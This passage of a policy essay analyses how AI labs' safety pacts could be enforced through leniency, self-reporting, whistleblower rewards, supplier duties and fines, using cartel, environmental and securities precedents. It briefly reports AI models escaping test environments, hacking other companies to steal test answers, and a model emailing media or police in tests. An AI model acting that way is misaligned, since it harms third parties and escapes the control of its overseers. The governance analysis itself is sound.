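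A more plausible joint breach is one without a plot, in which all the members gradually stop taking the pact seriously. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to make a slowdown possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* notes that the signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. The same pressure gives every lab an interest in a pact that looks strict but demands little. A lab that notices another's auditor checks hardly anything might keep quiet because its own auditor doesn't check much either.

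Once all its members are slack, the pact is rather like a cartel. Its members share a secret, outsiders bear the harm, and any member could expose the others. Silence is also harder to sustain with more members. Suppose six labs are all slack, the penalties and gains are as before, and a confession by one convicts them all. If a lab thinks each of the other five has a 7% chance of confessing, independently of the rest, it does better to confess. With only one other lab, that chance had to be 29%.

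Labs can all neglect a pact without ever agreeing to, so there may be no evidence like a cartel's meetings, messages and agreed prices. A lab that came forward could document its own neglect, but could only say what it believed the others were doing. Amnesty for collective neglect also makes sense only if an independent auditor or a regulator receives the report. If the labs enforce the pact on one another by contract, all the enforcers are guilty and none wants to hear a confession.

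### Would rivals report a cheat?

A lab's rivals are much better placed to detect a breach than a cartel's customers are to detect price-fixing, because the customers have no reason to know what prices would be without collusion. The rivals know the pact's rules because they are bound by them, they employ people who understand what a competitor's new model implies, and they lose ground if the competitor is cheating.

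Rivals' reports could also restore some of the fear of exposure that a lab loses when it has no partner who might confess. If a safety pact copied the American rule that keeps the best terms for cartels the authority has not yet heard of, a lone defector would have to confess before a rival reported it to get those terms. In the opening example, suppose the monitor has a 10% chance of discovering the breach itself and a 25% chance of receiving proof from a rival. If the two are independent, the total chance of discovery is 32.5%, which is just enough to make the lab confess.

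A 25% chance of proof is hard to reach, though, because a rival may have strong suspicions but no documents. It may also leave the other members to complain, since they were harmed just as much, or hold back because an inquiry would find fault with its own record.

The closest recent case is a security breach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, and had already reported it to law enforcement. An outsider with a reason to look found the problem first, but it had the evidence on its own computers. A lab that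 secretly cut a waiting period short would leave no traces on another company's computers.

Rivals may also accuse falsely. A complaint could tie up a competitor's best engineers for a month answering questions, and an accuser who faces no penalty when the inquiry finds nothing risks little by making an unfair one. Many false accusations would be sincere. When a competitor's model improves suddenly, outsiders can't easily tell a secret training run from a good idea, and people who have just lost the lead will tend to suspect the secret run.

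A pact could require accusers to submit their evidence confidentially to an independent auditor, and to pay for the inquiry if the accusation had no reasonable basis. It should also keep the auditor's findings from the accuser, or labs could use complaints to learn a rival's research plans. It should not penalise honest mistakes as heavily as malicious complaints, because labs would then report only what they can already prove, which may be very little.

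### Self-reporting in other fields

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, is the closest thing to a large, long-running trial of self-reporting by companies. It usually deals with a company that has broken an environmental rule on its own.

Civil fines under American environmental law have one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that takes back whatever the company gained by it. If a company meets the EPA's conditions for self-disclosure, the agency waives the gravity part when the company found the violation through systematic self-auditing, and cuts it by 75% when the company found it some other way. The agency can still collect the gain. The company must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of finding it, and in most cases correct it within 60 days. It must also come forward before a regulator would probably have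 found the violation anyway. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm don't qualify.

Several of these terms address problems that arise when one lab breaks the pact alone. If a lab skipped a test, gained 8 and then confessed, taking back the gain would leave it with 0, so it would at least not profit from breaking the rules and confessing. A lab's gain is mostly time, so the repayment might be a delay of the same length. The 21-day limit gives a lab less time to wait and see whether an auditor gets close, but it works only if somebody can later establish when the company knew about the breach.

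From 1995 to 2020, more than 10,000 entities disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities under the EPA's self-disclosure policies. In fiscal year 2025, the agency received 538 disclosures or audit agreements with new owners, covering 957 facilities. It concluded 2,127 civil enforcement cases that year, or about four for every disclosure or agreement (EPA, 2026).

The quality of the confessions is less impressive. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies reported under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the agency found by its usual methods. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the self-reported violations and 17% of the others. In one batch of 600 violations that the agency publicised, 511 were failures by a single telephone company to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

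A reporting failure can be serious, for instance if it means firefighters don't know what a building contains. So Pfaff and Sanchirico also compared the fines the agency would have charged without any discount, and these too suggested that the self-reported violations were minor. Their data are old, but the agency acknowledges that more than half of the disclosures up to 2020 concerned reporting and record-keeping.

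The policy's exclusion of serious harm must explain some of this, as must the fact that missing paperwork is easy to find and cheap to fix. A company with a costly emissions problem gains less from confessing, because it must pay for the repair and may also have to hand over what it saved by breaking the rules. A safety pact with similar terms might collect many confessions about late audit reports and none about secret training runs. Its monitor would be wrong to take the number of confessions as a sign that the pact was working.

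Researchers disagree about whether fear of inspection drives companies to use the policy, as the lone-offender model predicts. *Corporate self policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had not used the policy but had been found breaking an environmental law. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased disclosure. Large companies were more likely to disclose, and again the disclosures were mostly about reporting. Other research on the policy found that facilities were more likely to report themselves after a recent inspection or prosecution. If the first result is right, a monitor that spent more on audits would not necessarily receive more confessions, and the calculations in this section overstate the effect of that spending.

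American aviation has a more forgiving scheme for individuals. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 so that the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, does not hold the reports. NASA removes the names. If the regulator learns of a violation by other means, it generally waives the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days. The system has received around two million reports, which the industry uses to find hazards before they cause accidents.

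The waiver covers only pilots who break a rule inadvertently, so a similar waiver for labs wouldn't lead them to report defection, which is deliberate by definition. Such a waiver would suit a lab that discovers it has broken a pact by accident, for example because a team misread which models the waiting period covered. These accidents may well be more common than secret plans to defect, and a monitor would want to hear about them.

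### What happened to the labs that disclosed

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 covered at least two hacked companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Anthropic also recently disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Both labs published embarrassing facts about what had happened inside their own test systems, as a lab that had broken a pact's rules would be expected to do. But neither was confessing to defection, since no pact bound them and nobody has suggested that either wanted its agents to escape. OpenAI was also late by the standards of most self-reporting schemes, because one of its victims had already gone to law enforcement.

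Some of what followed was the early clean-up that Innes describes. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. According to Nolan, the company also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. Other labs also got a warning they could act on.

In October the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, sent both labs requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that report, adds that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

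*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only asked questions and was still assessing the replies. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

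The investigations may come to nothing. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents like these, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

This could discourage the next lab's managers from disclosing an incident. The two labs that came forward may now face an investigation, while any other lab that hid a similar incident would not. The Commission does not appear to have promised either company a lower fine for disclosing.

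But the lesson depends on what the next lab has to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that inquiries and fines after disclosure cost a lab 15 on average, and that discovery after a cover-up costs 100. If the lab's agents have hacked another company, that company can check its own logs, so the chance of discovery might be 80%. The expected cost of silence is then 80, and the lab should disclose even if the Commission's questions are unpleasant. If the lab has quietly used a new model before its waiting period ended, the chance of discovery might be 5%, so the expected cost of silence is only 5 and the lab keeps quiet.

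So the European investigations probably won't stop labs from admitting to hacks that their victims would report anyway. But they could well discourage a lab from confessing to something that nobody outside would notice, which is the kind of confession a pact's monitor most needs.

Even so, the Commission's AI Office had grounds to ask the two labs for more if it was right that their documents were inadequate. A cartel member also has to hand over good evidence to earn immunity. But the labs couldn't know beforehand how much a full and prompt disclosure would reduce their fines. The Commission publishes the percentage reductions for cartels. It could publish them for AI labs before the next incident, keeping the remaining fine high enough that a lab can't profit from breaking the rules and confessing.

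## Could employees and suppliers become the first reporters?

A lab that breaks a safety pact alone has no accomplices among its rivals, but it has many on its own staff. Training a model secretly during a pause requires someone to order it, engineers to prepare the data and keep the run going, and someone to find and pay for the computers. Any of these people could report the lab, as could the companies that rent it computers or sell it chips, so the race to confess might still take place among its staff and suppliers.

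Glad made a similar argument about companies that fix prices through software. Perhaps only a handful of executives know about a traditional cartel, and they have strong reasons to keep quiet. Pricing software has engineers who built it, data scientists who chose its inputs and account managers who sold it, any of whom might call the Antitrust Division. Glad described a "second race", between insider and company, alongside the race between companies for leniency. If a company spends weeks deciding whether to confess, one of its employees may report it first.

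For this to work against a defecting lab, enough people must know about the breach, and each must have some reason to report it.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Suppose *n* insiders know about a breach and each has a chance *q* of reporting it within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that they all stay silent is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one reports is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 0.5%, 200 insiders give a 63% chance of a report and 20 insiders give about 10%.

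In the earlier example, a lab did better to confess once its chance of discovery passed 30%, and the monitor alone had a 10% chance of finding the breach. With *q* at 0.5%, the chance of discovery would pass 30% for a breach that lasted a year and had just over 50 insiders. No insider would have to report it, because the lab's managers could make the same calculation and confess first.

But insiders don't decide independently. They have the same managers, lawyers and workplace culture, and they own shares in the same company. A lab planning a secret run would also choose people it trusted. Suppose the staff in four projects out of five are too loyal ever to report, while each insider in the fifth has a 2.5% chance of reporting. The average chance is still 0.5%, but at most one project in five would be reported, however many insiders each had.

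| Insiders who know | Chance of a report if they decide independently | Chance of a report if only one project in five has disloyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 8% |
| 50 | 22% | 14% |
| 200 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 20% |

In the last column, the chance never exceeds 20%, however many people know. Combining this with the monitor's 10% gives a total of at most 28%, so the lab would stay silent.

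One report can prompt others. After the death of Joshua Dean, who had reported safety problems at Boeing, ten more employees came forward, according to Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*. They had seen separate hazards without knowing about one another, and each account made the others more credible. A pact's monitor could similarly expect a long silence followed by several reports at once.

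The 0.5% is also only an assumption. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes estimated the rate at which insiders expose secrets, using scandals that eventually came out, including the Tuskegee syphilis study. His deliberately low figure was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, 200 insiders would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a breach in a year. The insiders in his cases had no reward for speaking, so a well-designed scheme should do better, but nobody knows by how much.

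Finally, *n* should count only people who know both what the lab is doing and that the pact forbids it. A technician who keeps the computers running may see a large job and not know that a pause is in force. Teaching staff the rules is a cheap way to increase *n*. The Antitrust Division's Procurement Collusion Strike Force, which looks for bid-rigging in public contracts, has trained more than 47,000 federal agents and compliance professionals to recognise it, and Glad credits the Strike Force with more than 85 convictions.

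### What would make an insider speak?

The Antitrust Division already offers leniency to individuals, and it works by lifting the threat of prison. An engineer who helps a lab break a voluntary pact faces no such threat, because doing so is not in itself a crime. The engineer does risk being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, and losing a job and perhaps a great deal of company stock. The useful amnesty would therefore come from the lab. Each member of a pact could promise in advance not to sue, dismiss or withhold shares from anyone who reports a breach to the pact's auditor.

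Even if the lab keeps that promise, the engineer ends up no better off than before, but a cash reward can change that. Suppose reporting would cost an engineer $3 million in lost shares and future pay, a report has a 50% chance of leading to a penalty, and the reward is 30% of the penalty. The reward would cover the engineer's loss on average only if the penalty were at least $20 million. Some engineers would report for much less because they thought it was right, and some would not report for any sum.

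A pact with no penalties, such as the White House Accord, cannot reward whistleblowers with a share of the penalties. Its members could instead pay into a reward fund at the start. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, pays whistleblowers from a fund that held about $319 million at the end of fiscal year 2025, though that money comes from companies that broke the law.

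The US Justice Department uses insiders in another way, to hurry companies into confessing. Its Criminal Division, which handles crimes such as corporate fraud and bribery, rewards insiders through the *Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program*. A company that receives an internal complaint has 120 days to report itself, and it may escape prosecution if it does so before the Department contacts it. According to a Justice Department fact sheet, the employee can still win an award after complaining to the company first.

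In March 2026 the Department adopted a version of this rule for all its criminal work except antitrust. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, a company must report "as soon as reasonably practicable", with a limit of 120 days. The National Law Review explains that the limit applies even if the company has not finished its own investigation.

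This rule would transfer well to a lab that breaks a pact alone. Before any complaint, the lab in the example puts its chance of discovery at 10%, so silence is worth 30 − 10 = 20. An internal complaint shows that at least one employee knows, objects and could go to the monitor. If the lab now puts the chance at 50%, silence is worth 30 − 50 = −20, and confessing, which is worth 0, is the better choice.

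The time limit would have to be much shorter, though. If Anthropic secretly cut short its 14-day waiting period and an engineer objected the same afternoon, a 120-day limit would let the company use the new model for about four months before confessing. A pact might allow a week. Labs would then confess to some breaches that turned out to be misunderstandings, but that seems tolerable.

### How well do rewards work?

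The SEC programme, the best-known American example, pays between 10% and 30% of the money collected in cases where penalties exceed $1 million. The figures below come from the SEC's report and two summaries: Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, and Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

| Fiscal year | Total awards | Awards to individuals | Average |
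|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

A few large awards dominate these totals. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of that year's award money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) also describes a whistleblower who identified important witnesses and documents in a complicated case but received nothing, because the SEC had collected no money by the time it issued its final order. An AI researcher weighing the career risk of reporting could not count on receiving an award.

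The Antitrust Division did not offer whistleblower rewards until July 2025, when it started a programme with the US Postal Service. The programme pays 15% to 30% of the money collected when a report leads to at least $1 million in fines or other recoveries. The crime must nominally affect the Postal Service, though lawyers at Arnold & Porter expect the agencies to interpret this requirement broadly. The Justice Department has described a "frenzy" of potential whistleblowers, according to Arnold & Porter's *Check Is in the Mail* (2026).

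The first award, made in January 2026, was $1 million for information about EBLOCK, an online auction company for used vehicles, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*. EBLOCK had bought a rival platform whose employees were sharing confidential bids with another company and agreeing on how much each would pay. EBLOCK did not promptly stop this, and it agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine, of which the insider received about 30%. One award doesn't show that the programme has changed how many cartels form, but the case shows an insider exposing a scheme that ran largely through a private online auction platform.

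*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for the companies' auditors and 7% for the SEC.

Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where employees can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered, they exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, such as the clear records left by bills to the government, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

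Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found that in 82% of cases, employees who gave their names were fired, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. Their sample includes only exposed frauds, so it cannot show how many employees knew about other frauds and kept quiet.

### Ships that dump oil

The closest parallel to a lone defector is a ship that illegally discharges oily water at sea. An international treaty, MARPOL, requires ships to clean the oily water from their engine rooms before discharging it. Cleaning takes time and money, so some crews bypass the equipment with a hidden hose or pipe, known as a magic pipe, and write false entries in the ship's oil record book. The ship breaks the treaty alone and far from any inspector, while its competitors pay to comply.

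The United States can seldom prosecute a foreign ship for dumping on the high seas, so it prosecutes the ship for bringing a false record book into an American port. Under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, a court can give up to half of the fine to the people whose information led to the conviction.

In August 2013 a newly hired engineer on the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess* found a magic pipe, reported it to the British authorities and left the ship when it reached Southampton. Two senior engineers had the pipe removed and told their staff to lie to investigators. Princess Cruise Lines pleaded guilty and paid $40 million, and the judge awarded the engineer $1 million. In an earlier case against the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, a court gave 12 crew members $437,500 each. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for such rewards, reviewed 100 prosecutions under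 the Act and credited whistleblowers in about three-quarters of them.

These crews are small, and with *q* at 0.5%, 20 people have only about a 10% chance of exposing a breach in a year. A large reward could make up for the small number of witnesses. If it raises *q* to 5%, the same 20 people have a 64% chance, about the same as for 200 insiders at the lower rate.

The parallel with seafarers is weaker on money. An award of $437,500 is many years' wages for most seafarers, but a senior researcher at a leading lab can earn more than that in a year. A pact would need a much larger reward to tempt the researcher, and so a much larger penalty or fund to pay for it. American prosecutors also have two advantages that a pact's monitor currently lacks. A false record book is a crime, and the ship has to come into port, where an inspector can board it and check the engineer's story. Checking a report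 about a secret training run would require someone with the right to enter the lab.

Labs do not yet keep an equivalent of the oil record book that ships carry. A pact could require a log in which a named engineer signs for every large training run. The monitor could then check a whistleblower's account against the log, and anyone asked to sign a false entry would know for certain that they had witnessed a breach.

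### Cloud providers and chip suppliers

Suppliers know less about a lab's intentions than its engineers do, but they have records. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and a chip maker knows how many chips it delivered. Neither can easily tell whether the chips are training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers, but a supplier could reveal that a lab which claimed to be pausing had just doubled its order.

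The European Commission's treatment of firms that help cartels suggests a way to involve suppliers. It fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that organised cartel meetings, although the firm sold none of the products concerned. A pact could require its members to buy large amounts of computing only from suppliers that agreed to report suspected breaches and to pay a penalty if they concealed one. A supplier that knowingly helped a lab to defect would then be jointly guilty of the breach, and either party could provide evidence against the other by confessing.

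The supplier would probably report first, because it has less to gain from keeping quiet. Suppose it faces the same penalty of 100 and the same 10% chance of discovery, but earns only 5 from the extra business. Keeping quiet is worth 5 − 10 = −5 and reporting is worth 0, so it would report even if it trusted the lab completely.

This calculation assumes that the supplier doesn't mind losing the customer, but a leading lab may be one of a cloud provider's largest customers. Amazon and Google, which both rent computing power to Anthropic, have also invested in it, and Google competes with it. A supplier that owned part of a defecting lab would lose by exposing it, while one that competed with the lab would have a reason to exaggerate the breach.

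If suppliers had a duty to report, a defecting lab would most likely keep them ignorant, by telling them that the chips were serving customers or by moving the training run to a data centre it owned. So the duty would need to include some checking, such as asking labs to certify what their largest jobs are for. A defecting lab would then have to lie in writing to a supplier that would be penalised for ignoring warning signs.

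### Fewer witnesses

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research, so the number of people who witness any one project is probably falling. If a secret training run needed 200 people a few years ago and needs 20 now, the formula's estimate of the chance that someone speaks up falls from 63% to about 10%, even if each person is as willing to speak as before. Managers could also screen 20 people for loyalty more carefully than 200.

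AI agents do leave records. Glad argues that when price-fixers turn to software, "the paper trail does not disappear. It multiplies", because every query to a model leaves a log. The same is true inside a lab, where the instructions to a team of agents might describe a breach more fully than any email between engineers. But a human colleague may raise the alarm unprompted, whereas someone with access has to read and understand a log before anyone deletes it.

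A lab's AI agents might conceivably report a breach. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which its model Claude Opus 4, given wide permissions and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, sometimes emailed the media or law enforcement. A pact's monitor should not count on this, because a defecting lab controls its models' training and internet access and is unlikely to assign secret work to a model it expects to report the breach. A model could also misread the evidence and accuse an innocent lab.

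With fewer human witnesses, the pact would depend more on giving each remaining witness a strong reason to report. It could also add witnesses by placing evaluators inside the lab or requiring a minimum number of people to approve each large run.

### What the law protects now

In the United States, an employee who reported a breach of a voluntary safety pact would be in a weak legal position. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that no single federal law covers all whistleblowers. Protections for private employees mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, and breaking a promise to other labs isn't necessarily illegal.

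California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law with protections specifically for workers at frontier AI developers. It protects workers who report dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold that Sayidali and colleagues consider too high. A shortened waiting period or a skipped test would rarely meet it.

But SB 53 also protects employees who report that a developer has broken the Act itself, which may matter more for a pact. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a lab wrote its pact duties into that framework, a secret breach could violate California law, and an employee could report it to the state's attorney general with legal protection. The members of a pact could make writing these duties into the framework a condition of joining.

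California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training computers may not qualify, and neither may a contractor. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. The law also pays no rewards, and since its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, even a reward of 30% of the fine would be at most $300,000.

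SB 53's protections for employees may not last either. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, drafted a bill in June that would override state AI laws for three years. Whether the bill would remove these protections depends on its final wording.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass, and included contractors. By late August neither version had become law.

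Even under Grassley's standard, an engineer who knew that a lab had started a training run two weeks early might struggle to show a substantial and specific danger, since the run might be safe. Wilson and colleagues recommend a rule that would suit a pact better, because it would also protect employees who tell the government that a company has violated its own public commitments. The engineer would then need only a copy of the commitment and evidence that the lab had broken it.

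The European Union protects more people. Since 2 August 2026 its general whistleblower directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, and it covers contractors, former employees and suppliers' staff as well as current employees. An employer that punishes someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. But the directive, too, protects only reports of broken law, so reports about a purely voluntary pact would again be unprotected. It also does not require rewards for reporting.

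Proposals for verifying international AI agreements give insiders a larger role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, lists whistleblowers among ten ways to detect unauthorised training or hidden data centres. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues make whistleblower programmes one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as security features built into chips and separate devices that monitor data centres. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, while much of the hardware still needs years of research. But they rate the programmes' effectiveness as unclear because it depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

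### What AI insiders have done so far

No employee is publicly known to have reported a lab for secretly breaking a pact with its rivals. The nearest case concerns a promise that a lab made alone. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of very advanced AI. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that. Outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. Insiders revealed the shortfall within a year, but too late to help the team, which had already collapsed.

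The same month, the public learned that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI dropped the practice after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while the risks they feared were often legal.

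In July 2024 OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that their agreements made them give up whistleblower rewards and ask permission before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to present broken safety promises as a way of misleading investors. That argument applies only to companies that have made promises and have investors to mislead.

A more recent case shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and employees deciding whether to speak up will notice that.

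### Secrecy, false reports and loyalty

Labs have good reasons for some secrecy. A training method can be worth billions, and a whistleblower could take it to a competitor while claiming to report a breach. Wilson and colleagues reply that an insider can often reveal a problem without revealing the method, and can give any trade secrets to the authorities alone. American law already protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. It probably wouldn't protect an engineer who took the same documents to a pact's private auditor to report a broken promise. The pact's members would have to grant that protection by contract.

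False reports are a burden. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, and two people sent some 12,000 of them. That year it barred five claimants from its whistleblower programme, which it can do to people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards. A pact with a handful of members would receive far fewer tips. Most of the mistaken ones would probably come from people who saw a large computing job running and didn't know that the auditor had approved it. An auditor with a list of declared runs could settle those in an hour, without telling anyone outside the lab.

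Rewards can also tempt an insider to wait, because a longer breach may bring a larger penalty and so a larger reward. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. It also reduced four awards because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Pact drafters should be careful about copying that second rule, because the people who carried out a secret training run know the most about it.

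Damage to trust inside the lab is harder to deal with. A manager who fears informers will share information with fewer people, and may exclude safety staff first because they are the most likely to object. The lab would then be better at hiding breaches and worse at noticing its own mistakes. Rewards would do less harm if they were paid only for reporting breaches that the lab failed to correct after an internal complaint, because employees could then raise doubts with their managers without seeming to be collecting evidence. But an internal complaint would also warn a dishonest manager and leave time to destroy files, so insiders with evidence of a deliberate breach would need to be able to report it without complaining internally first.

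Many AI employees seem willing to put safety before their employer's lead. More than 1,200 signed the July 2026 statement asking for help with a slowdown. But signing with a thousand colleagues is much safer than reporting your own team. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one employee expected official reporting channels to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". Courts are unlikely to remedy such subtle consequences. Other employees may believe the world is safer if their own lab stays ahead, and so see silence as the responsible choice.

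Loyalty to a country can be stronger still, and the penalty for breaking it much heavier. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A pact between American labs could protect its whistleblowers with contracts and American law. An agreement that included labs in rival countries would need a government willing to take whistleblowers in.

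## What could replace criminal penalties?

Leniency is worth only as much to a lab as the penalty it removes. The White House Accord sets no penalty, so amnesty for breaking it would be worth nothing. A pact can offer leniency only if breaking it would otherwise harm the lab.

### Does the penalty have to be criminal?

The European record suggests that leniency can work without the threat of prison. The European Commission cannot imprison anyone, yet in the survey that Lapenta cites, leniency accounted for 80% of the cartels detected in the EU. The share was about half in Canada and Korea, which can imprison price-fixers. This doesn't show that the threat of prison discourages confession, because a high share may mean either that an authority attracts many confessions or that it finds few cartels in other ways. But company fines are clearly enough to produce confessions. The players in the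 Bigoni experiment also risked only money, and leniency still reduced the number of cartels they formed.

The case for prison is that people, not companies, decide to break the rules. A manager who owns 1% of a company bears $15 million of a $1.5 billion fine, but must serve a prison sentence personally. The threat of prison also gives each manager a reason to confess, whatever the company decides. American officials put great weight on this, and the number of detected cartels rose sharply after the United States widened leniency in 1993. But American fines rose in the same period, and countries that imprison price-fixers also differ from others in their damages rules and in how hard they investigate, so it is hard to tell how much of the American record is due to prison.

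Prison would also be a poor penalty for breaching a safety pact in some ways. A criminal offence needs a clear definition, and Alaga and Schuett could not define when two models are similar enough that both should be paused. Labs would be unlikely to join a voluntary pact that could send their executives to prison over a disagreement about similarity.

A company fine can replace prison only if it is big enough. For cartels, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

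### How large must the penalty be?

Suppose a lab gains *G* by breaking a pact, has a chance *p* of being caught, and pays a penalty *S* if that happens. Keeping the pact is worth 0, and breaking it is worth *G* − *pS* on average. The lab therefore keeps the pact only if *pS* is greater than *G*, which means

*S* > *G* / *p*

If the gain is $2 billion and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty must exceed $10 billion.

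This assumes that a lab keeps its gain even when caught. If the monitor could take the gain back, the lab would profit only in the 80% of cases that stay secret, and the penalty on top of repayment would need to exceed $8 billion. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would reduce the required penalty more, to just over $4 billion, even if the lab kept its gain.

Two billion dollars may be a low estimate of the gain. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* that Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November 2026. If a secret lead raised the value of such a lab by 1%, the gain would be $17.5 billion, and at a 20% chance of discovery the penalty would have to exceed $87.5 billion to outweigh it. That is more than the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised in the listing, a record according to CBS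 News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Fines for breaking a law

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while giving government bodies the power to check them. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends such laws by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. These laws would cover a pact's duties if its members wrote those duties into their frameworks. A lab could later rewrite its framework, but it would have to do so openly, which would be withdrawal rather than defection.

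The fines, however, are far below the $10 billion in the example. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework owes California at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. California would have to prove at least 10,000 separate violations to reach $10 billion. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). It also gives private parties no right to sue. An earlier text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million.

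Neither state is known to have fined a lab under these laws. New York could not have done so yet, though its attorney general announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California's law did not cover OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, a gap that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

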